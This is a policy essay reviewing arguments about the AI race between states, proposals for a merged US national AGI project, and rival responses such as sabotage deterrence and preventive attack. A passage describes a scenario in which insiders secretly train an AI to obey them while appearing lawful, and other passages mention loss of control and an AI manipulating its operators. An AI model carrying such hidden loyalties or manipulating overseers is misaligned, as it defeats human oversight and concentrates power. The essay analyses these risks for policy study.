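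The same premises also imply a greater danger from losing control of the system. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its owner too if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very fast to put one state decisively ahead, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Fast progress leaves less time to learn how to control it. Even a state that avoided these dangers would have put enormous power in the hands of whoever ran the project. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would prefer mutual restraint to racing, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

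They reach that result more easily than the worked example does because they assign a higher payoff to mutual restraint. In the example, a mutual pause only postpones the contest, so it is worth half as much as a win. A government that wanted only security, and expected the pause to last, would value it as highly as winning. If that government's payoff is 1 for remaining secure and 0 for being dominated or suffering a catastrophe, racing against a pauser is worth 0.85 to it and joining the pause is worth 1. It will therefore pause if its rival does, however small the risk of catastrophe. The dispute over which game states are in is therefore partly about whether they want security or supremacy, and whether a pause could last.

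Fear can still start a race between governments that want only security. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, they will build. They would hold back if inspections lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%, even though some doubt remained. In a shorter version, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), Katzke and Futerman add that the worse states expect a race to be, the weaker the verification they will tolerate. Katzke and Futerman put less faith in public promises, because no realistic penalty for breaking one could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

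### Doubts about the prize

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions the premise that winning brings a decisive advantage. A state might need to be fifteen generations of AI ahead of its rival to dominate it, and a one-generation lead might matter little. Getting that far ahead is hard if computing power and data bring diminishing returns, because the leader then needs more of both for each step than its followers do. Followers can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, or steal the model itself. On a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined state attackers, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three.

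An intelligence explosion might still create a large enough lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would also make loss of control more likely, and that if control were lost, no government would have the advantage. They do not regard any of these points as conclusive, since AI may also, for example, improve defences against hacking and make a lead easier to protect.

They make their argument with a series of payoff tables, in which the numbers only rank the outcomes. In their reconstruction, advocates of racing assign 4 to racing alone, 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to a mutual race and 0 to being left behind. Accounting for the dangers of a race lowers the mutual race from 2 to 1, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about decisive advantage lower racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. The benefits of cooperation then raise mutual restraint from 3 to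 5, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

A trust dilemma requires each state to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which in these tables is true only after the last step. Making a mutual race more dangerous is not enough to create one. If a mutual race became worse than being left behind, the game would become chicken, in which each state wants to race only if the other holds back.

The two papers complement each other. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, rivals have reason to attack and control is harder. Otherwise, the losers of the race can catch up, so losing is bearable. Neither paper rules out a large but temporary lead that benefits the state holding it without alarming rivals enough to provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count the pursuit of such a lead as a race to AGI, since it has no end point, and Katzke and Futerman distinguish it from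 a race to superintelligence. A government could accept both papers' arguments and still try to stay ahead in AI generally, although its rivals might not be able to tell this apart from a race to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, a certainty they consider unrealistic. Like Rendall and colleagues, they warn that a state that races could provoke its rival into racing too. In 2025 they pointed out that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries.

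### If leaders think the risk is low

All of these arguments depend on what leaders believe, and leaders may think a catastrophe is unlikely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before a state does better to hold back when its rival does. Each side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, W if it wins, and −D if there is a catastrophe. Holding back is better once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), which is the worked example's condition on a different scale. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

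The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a state that holds back while its rival builds cannot retaliate afterwards. The formula does not include how bad losing would be, so fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does increase the assurance a state needs before it will hold back. The essay also quotes Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty, which is stronger on this point. He argues that if a lag of months could become permanent, both sides would be so tempted to break out, and so afraid of the other doing it, that no agreement would be stable.

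Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect verification would be enough is much weaker if estimates of risk are low. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, the government that wants only security should pause if it is at least 74% sure that its rival will. At a 1% risk, it has to be 98% sure. The game is still a trust dilemma, but few inspection systems could provide that much trust. Low estimates of risk weaken their warning about attack less, because a leader who believes that superintelligence is perfectly controllable still has to worry about what rivals will do to stop it. Their warning about concentrated power may not deter leaders who expect to hold that power themselves.

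Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion could also fail. A leader who expects both a safe system and a decisive lead will prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that leaders act on perceived incentives, which may differ from the real ones.

One such leader is enough to start a race. Suppose that, in the worked example, one government puts C at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The more worried government would pause if its rival did, but the rival will race regardless, so both race. Even if the rival shared its fears, the worried government might race because it suspected that the rival did not. The RAND model leaves out this problem by assuming that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way.

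An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that leaders will race even if they think a catastrophe is likely, because the alternative is guaranteed defeat. But holding back guarantees defeat only if the rival races. The article therefore describes how states in a trust dilemma can end up racing, and does not show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly regard loss of control as damaging. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, the safety institutes that several countries then founded, and Biden's order on safety-test results, which is no longer in force. But a safety institute costs little enough that a government could found one and still think winning was worth the risk.

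## Arguments about what a single national project would change at home

Models of racing states treat each country as a single player, so they leave out what a merger into one national project would change at home. Supporters of a national project expect four benefits: protection against theft, an end to racing between domestic companies, a lead that the government can use to work on safety, and a lawful chain of command over a dangerous technology. A government could get some of these without a merger, and might not get the others even with one.

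### What the proposals ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a single national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He expects the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, once officials see superintelligence as a decisive weapon. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers would not have to become government employees, since the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing for military aircraft. Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks the alternatives are worse.

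That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It was the first of 32 recommendations, and all twelve commissioners endorsed it. The two specific measures they proposed were multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a "DX" rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order. Neither measure would merge the companies or give officials control of their research. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Despite its name, the programme could therefore put more public money into the domestic race without otherwise changing it.

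The most practical account is *America's Superintelligence Project* by Harris and Harris (2025). Their firm, Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at leading AI companies, about how a partnership between government and industry could work. Many of the people they quote are anonymous, and they redacted long passages, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

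### Protection against theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has a copy of the model. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, and conclude that the United States has no real lead until it secures those developers. Aschenbrenner argues that security alone is reason enough for a government project, because only a government can provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection needed to resist a determined foreign intelligence service.

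Sabotage makes theft easier. A former special forces operator described to Harris and Harris an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. The owner would then have to stop work or move it to a less secure building, where thieves could reach the weights. That flaw is cheap to fix, but others are not. Several teams have studied whether existing data centres could be upgraded to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and have tentatively concluded that they could not. A national project that took over the companies' data centres tomorrow would have the same weaknesses until it built new sites.

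Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them. It would also be a more tempting target, and foreign states might attack before its defences were ready. If it grew bigger than all the companies it replaced combined, it could also have more staff and buildings for spies to target. Forethought thinks a single project is more likely to keep out less capable thieves than to keep out China, which has the means to steal the model weights and would try harder.

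The government could also protect several companies at once, or make strong security a condition of doing business. The threat of theft is therefore a good argument for government involvement in security, but a weaker one for merging the companies. Harris and Harris themselves want the government to secure the existing developers whether or not it starts a national project.

Secrecy would limit outside scrutiny of a national project's safety. Competing companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A merged project would have no domestic competitor with the expertise to expose its mistakes. Harris and Harris were told repeatedly that companies already filter what they tell the government. They want overseers to talk directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did.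 That would help officials with access to the project, but not independent scientists. The project would be hard to hide, so foreign governments would know that the United States was building something enormous, even though most experts who could judge its safety would have no access to it.

### What the state would add

Before companies spent as much as they do now, money was the obvious thing for a government to offer. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025), who work with the AI trends research group Epoch AI, calculated how much computing power a US project could buy if it received the same share of national income as earlier programmes. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of gross domestic product and the Apollo moon programme 0.8%, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy.

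Three years of spending at Apollo's level would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. Berg and Ho also made a second estimate by projecting the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and pooling most of the chips in American hands. That gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, which would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could get that power by taking over some of the gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027.

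The result assumes ample money and political support, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could cut off the supply. Engineers would also need time for trial runs before attempting a run that large.

Companies have since passed the spending levels in the estimate. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). With a fifth company included, the total is as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

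| Annual spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| A project at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | 122 |
| A project at Apollo's peak share of GDP | 244 |
| Amazon alone in 2026 | about 220 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | 720–740 |

The comparison is rough, because the company totals include spending on things like Amazon's warehouses, and much of the new computing power will serve customers. Even so, a government that matched Apollo would add only about a third to what these four companies already invest. Harris and Harris doubted that the government could pay for a whole project even in 2025, when the big cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. They suggested letting investors keep the profits from any models the project could safely sell.

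More money would not necessarily produce more computers. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity. A DX rating, the highest priority for US defence orders, would require suppliers to fill a national project's orders first, but other customers would wait longer unless suppliers expanded.

Public money could matter more if investors lost patience. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in one day in October, and that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to -$42.4 billion in a year. A government could keep building through a slump, but a slump would also ease the race between companies, which may be a reason not to.

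Harris and Harris list security, oversight and research on controlling superintelligence as things investors have little reason to pay for. A government could pay for all of them without merging any companies. Only a merger, however, would put computers that now belong to competitors under a single owner.

### A longer lead or a faster race

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American resources would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Merging the best-known developers would not achieve this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total. A government that took over OpenAI and Anthropic would get their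 researchers and rental contracts, but few chips. To pool the chips, it would have to bring in the cloud companies and decide which of their customers to cut off.

Building superintelligence sooner can leave more time for caution. Suppose the leading American developer is on course to build it in five years and the leading Chinese developer in six. If merging the American developers into one project brought their date forward to year four, the American lead would grow from one year to two. The project could then pause for a year to study a system just short of superintelligence and still finish in year five, a year ahead of the Chinese developer. Safety researchers would probably learn more from that system than from the weaker ones they would otherwise have had.

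If China also merges its developers and gains a year, the dates become year four and year five. The lead is one year again, as it was at the start, but everyone has a year less to prepare.

Forethought suggests that China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the US, or might have too little computing power to keep up. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. Even so, if Chinese developers are as divided as American ones, pooling their chips would speed up the largest Chinese project by about as much as pooling American chips would speed up the largest American one.

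The American gain could also be smaller than a year. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, because fewer teams would be trying different ideas. Its best guess is that centralisation would intensify the race with China without making an American victory much more likely.

### Would a government be more careful?

A lead protects people only if someone decides to use it for safety. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and doubts that competing companies could agree to do so. A merged project wouldn't need an agreement between companies, because it could make the decision on its own.

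Merging the companies would reduce racing much less if the alternative were well-regulated companies than if it were unregulated competition. Forethought points out that regulation could slow all the companies together, and that competition sometimes rewards safety. Teams inside a single project might also compete. Forethought admits that good regulation is hard to write for such a young field and might never arrive. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow once AI was improving itself from week to week.

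Aschenbrenner's own example shows how hard it could be for a government to decide whether to delay training. Safety tests give ambiguous results, and the project's leaders consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would handle this competently, only that start-ups would do worse. Merging the companies into one project would not remove the foreign rival, and the project may exist to beat that rival. Forethought warns that a project sold to the public as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

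The commission's proposal does little to ease that worry, since its recommendation on AGI contains no safety measures. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken first said, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability," and then acknowledged that there were risks to confront.

Harris and Harris take loss of control more seriously. They want a senior technical official whose only job is to assess it, with authority over the whole project and direct access to its leaders. They also want the project to be able to halt if the evidence is bad. But most of the officials and specialists they spoke to doubted that the government could run frontier AI from day to day, so they would limit it to supervision. The companies' engineers would then make most daily decisions, under new incentives. Whether the project was more careful than the companies would depend heavily on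 those incentives and on how much the supervisors understood.

### How a small group could take power

In his argument about command, Aschenbrenner first warns that if superintelligence is left to private companies, an unelected chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. He notes that the US armed forces already have the means to seize power, but that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them. By contrast, he says, the special arrangements for governing AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

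Restraints on armed forces work because a coup needs many people, any of whom can refuse, but AI could take over their jobs. Aschenbrenner himself observes that a chief executive plotting a coup would not need staff to cooperate, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would be true of an official in charge of a national project. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and that security would require keeping the group around that person small.

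Forethought describes how merging AI companies into a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. In its scenario, a few people inside the project train its AI to obey them secretly while appearing to obey the law. With no competing product available, the government uses that AI across the armed forces and the civil service. Few people outside the project have the expertise to find the hidden loyalty, and none has a similarly strong AI to resist with. When the conspirators give the order, the AI carries it out without needing soldiers or clerks who might refuse. If several companies made comparable systems, the government could buy from more than one, and each company would have a motive to expose a rival's tampering.

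A merger would also widen the gap between the project's models and those available to everyone else. Competing companies have to sell good models to stay in business, but a single project could keep its best ones to itself. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the immediate danger has passed, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. Until then, the public would depend on the project's leaders for access.

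Competition offers only partial protection, since one company might pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. Another rule would require the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best.

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from its developers') below 10%, which is lower than many others in the field estimate. Someone with a much higher estimate, who also believed a merger would allow more time for safety, could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer a single project. Forethought thinks the choice between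 one project and several matters less than how well the government runs or regulates them.

### Proposed safeguards

The most common proposal is to prevent any one person from using the system alone. Harris and Harris modeled their version on nuclear weapons controls. Major decisions would need independent approval from several people, who would undergo regular checks for signs of coercion or foreign influence. If an AI became persuasive enough to manipulate its operators, nobody would be allowed to question it without a colleague present.

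Harris and Harris acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A missile crew decides whether to launch and at what target, while an AI accepts almost any instruction. Project staff would therefore need a way to check the instructions, but Harris and Harris do not say how that would work.

Other safeguards would restrict what the project may do. Forethought suggests that it could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly less advanced models with many companies that would adapt and sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm its senior officials, and thinks allied democracies could provide a further check as partners in the project.

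The weak point of all these rules is that a government has to write them before the project is powerful, and they have to keep working after it is. A company that stops selling its best models loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly that breaks a rule on access loses nothing unless someone can enforce the rule. Forethought had seen no plan that it considered close to robust enough. Harris and Harris also want checks in place from the beginning, but they want the project to start quickly because secure data centres take years to build. Those demands conflict, since overseers need time to design and test their procedures.

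### Alternatives to a merger

Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable, though governments have rarely taken over a whole industry because its products had military uses. Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but private firms produce most of these, and the state keeps secret only the last steps that turn them into weapons. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the government controls so much of the work. AI may resemble electricity if it becomes a weapon only when combined with secret data and military equipment. Hacking fits that view less well, because a general model needs few additions to become a hacking tool.

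Rising costs would not necessarily lead to a single project either. Forethought notes that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. For example, if each spent $100 billion on training and they split $250 billion in revenue equally, each would make a profit of $25 billion. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government that wants influence can use contracts instead.

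In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, call for a large national programme without the Manhattan Project's secrecy. They model it on the Apollo programme because Apollo was public and civilian and produced technologies with many uses. The programme would help small businesses adopt AI, fund safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect, build shared data resources and expand the supply of energy. They argue that secret, military development would destroy public trust, just as nuclear power suffered from its association with nuclear weapons.

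Such a programme would avoid much of the concentration of power, but the companies would keep racing. Chessen and Martell also expect a peaceful image to reduce the risk of conflict with China. Apollo is a doubtful precedent for that, since the United States undertook it to beat the Soviet Union to the moon.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. His objection covers Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to own half of the big AI companies. He argues that under either form, officials would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, whereas in a market many firms can try and so discover what works. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

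Thierer's argument is persuasive for ordinary products, where a failed experiment mostly hurts the firm that tried it. It is less persuasive for superintelligence, because one failed experiment could hurt everyone and people who fear loss of control would welcome slower progress. He also treats equity stakes much like outright ownership, though a stake would usually leave the company free to choose what it trains.

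## Arguments about how rival states would respond

The domestic case for a merger assumes that other governments would let the project finish. They might instead speed up their own projects, sabotage this one, or go to war to stop it. Their choice would depend on what they thought superintelligence could do and on how the project looked to them.

### Why a national project could alarm a rival

Merging a country's leading AI developers under its government would worsen the security dilemma, because foreign officials would find it harder to assume that the government was buying chips to win customers, as they can when a company buys them. This would be especially true if the government described its aim as "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as the congressional commission did.

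Merging AI companies into one national project could also make an attack easier. Several companies with data centres in many places are hard to stop all at once, but a project that trained its best models at one or two secure sites would give an attacker an obvious target. In an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND advises against creating any single point whose loss would halt the work.

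Waiting would become more dangerous for the rival too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at perhaps 100 times a person's pace. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and a rival six months behind would be missing about five years of progress at the old rate. Its leaders would have to decide whether to try to stop the project while they still could, before they knew whether it would work.

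The American government could promise to use superintelligence only for defence. But the promise would matter most after the project succeeded, when nobody could enforce it and a later president could drop it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even without an urgent quarrel, a state may attack a rival because it cannot trust what that rival will do once it is stronger. Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race to superintelligence invites attack depends on the same problem.

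Foreign leaders who doubt that superintelligence is coming have much less to fear. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American projects closely and competently. It adds that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models can be scaled up to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then obtain the results through espionage and put them to better use. Chinese leaders may also be less worried because they doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory, but a national project would remove that doubt.

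### Deterrence by sabotage

In a strategy paper published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposed a Manhattan-style project to build superintelligence. They argued that China would find both likely outcomes intolerable, because the United States would either control a superintelligence and be able to dictate terms, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

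*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the project as a desert compound that satellites could easily spot and missiles could easily hit, with a research staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals. In one of the outcomes it charts, the project outpaces China and stays under control but never produces a superweapon, and Beijing still condemns it as a severe escalation. The United States could therefore provoke China by seeking dominance and gain nothing from the attempt.

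Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage can prevent bids for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike. A state that suspected a rival of seeking dominance would begin with espionage, for example by exploiting an unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging software Slack. Once it knew what to attack, it could sabotage the work covertly. Insiders could corrupt the training data, and hackers could make chips fail more often or subtly disrupt a training run so that the finished model performed worse than expected.

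If covert sabotage failed, a rival state could openly use cyberattacks to delete code or disable cooling systems and power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that superpowers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. It holds that this is true whether or not they recognise it, because attacking a data centre is much easier than defending one. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. The paper proposes that rivals agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States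 and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The resulting stalemate would postpone superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack, so the peace holds as long as nobody attacks. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to attack over what its rival is building at home, and it may lose the ability to do so if it waits too long. MAIM could therefore improve arms-race stability by making a bid for dominance futile, but weaken crisis stability by giving states a reason to strike early.

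### Would the threat work?

A deterrent threat needs a workable means of attack and a threshold that both sides can see. The other side must also believe that it would be attacked if it crossed the threshold, and only then. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr has since restated their objections that the threshold is unclear, the threat is hard to believe, and intelligence about rival projects is unreliable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also thinks MAIM falls short as it stands, and his 2025 critique identifies changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

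The threshold for sabotage is hard to define. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states sabotage "destabilizing" projects, and they are most worried about AI research that runs entirely without people, as distinct from research that AI assists. A laboratory could move from assisted to fully automated research over several months without any change visible to satellites. The founding of a national project would be much easier to see, but a rival that attacked for that reason alone might do so years before any superintelligence existed. Meanwhile, a private company could reach full automation, the more important threshold, without announcing it.

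Sabotage must also delay a project for long enough to matter. The cheap attack that Harris and Harris report could disable a data centre for at least six months. That delay would be very useful against a rival three months ahead, but much less so against one two years ahead. The researchers would keep their knowledge, and copies of the model might survive elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

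Supporters of a national project want the government to take over partly because it could keep foreign spies out. But security good enough to do that would also block the quieter forms of sabotage, leaving a rival determined to stop the project with few options other than missiles.

A threat to fire missiles at American data centres is hard to believe because the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think neither superpower is likely to go to war over activity that appears harmless, and they cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* in support.

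Covert sabotage is more plausible, but it is a poor deterrent. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. Engineers who think a bug caused the failure will fix it and start again. To deter the rival state, the saboteur has to let its government know what happened, and that government can then retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance which steps they would take and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. This would reduce the danger of misunderstanding, but a missile strike would be no less reckless if it were announced in advance.

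Assurance may be the hardest condition to meet. Under MAIM, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. A nervous or opportunistic government could therefore attack data centres that only served customers, and a state that expected this would gain little by holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to distinguish ordinary services from dangerous projects. AI systems might examine the code at a site and report only whether it complied, though the researchers admit this is speculative. With reliable inspections, states would not have to depend on spies, and sabotage could serve as the penalty for breaking an agreement, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

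Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. This is nearly the opposite of leaving data centres vulnerable. The strategy would make an attack less tempting and so improve crisis stability. But if a resilient state did seek dominance, its rivals would have fewer ways to respond other than racing.

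### When a state might attack first

The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), later revised as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines whether AGI could prompt a state to make this kind of attack. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that the paper identifies four factors: how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

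Rival states are under the most pressure to take risks when their leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to take risks.

Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely in absolute terms. Leaders might risk it if they believed that losing the race would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that destroyed them anyway, which is very hard for a nuclear power to believe when its rival also has nuclear weapons. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the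 United States, but neither host country has nuclear weapons.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is probably because a state with AGI would have better weapons and defences than its rivals, and would know what it stood to lose. A national project could therefore be most dangerous just after it succeeded. If the United States reached AGI first, it might be tempted to sabotage China's programme, and Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have another reason to fear the project from the start.

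Warning leaders about superintelligence is risky because so much of their response depends on what they believe. Clark points out that the better they understand how powerful AI might become, the more likely they may be to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger could strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over it.

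### Whether superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence

The incentive to attack would be much weaker if a state could lose the race and still defend itself. Fearon argues in the RAND collection that at least a state with well-protected nuclear weapons could do so. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. In his view, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

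To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. For example, if an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the attack would have only a 37% chance of success. To raise that to 99%, each step would need a 99.999% chance of success.

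The defender could also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing routes at random so that no intelligence could predict them. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that countries worried about AI finding their submarines at sea could move them to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

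Fearon allows one large exception, an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders or generals. It would defeat all these measures, but he considers it fanciful. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it does not show how a superintelligence could get around any particular countermeasure. Fearon's case is strongest for the early years of AGI, when factories would still have to produce new weapons and armed forces would still have to field them. It is weaker for a superintelligence that could act in ways nobody had foreseen.

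If Fearon is right, China could tolerate losing the race and would have less reason to attack a national project. The United States would also have less reason to start one, since it would gain less from winning. But Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Fearon himself thinks AGI could temporarily make existing nuclear forces more vulnerable and set off an expensive effort to restore them. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

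### The case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps makes the collection's main argument that a fast race could be stabilising. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for a similar mistake.

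Kreps also expects AGI to help governments anticipate the consequences of their moves. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the blockade and how the conflict might develop. Rival governments would keep their own systems but could agree on common assumptions and formats, so that their forecasts began to converge.

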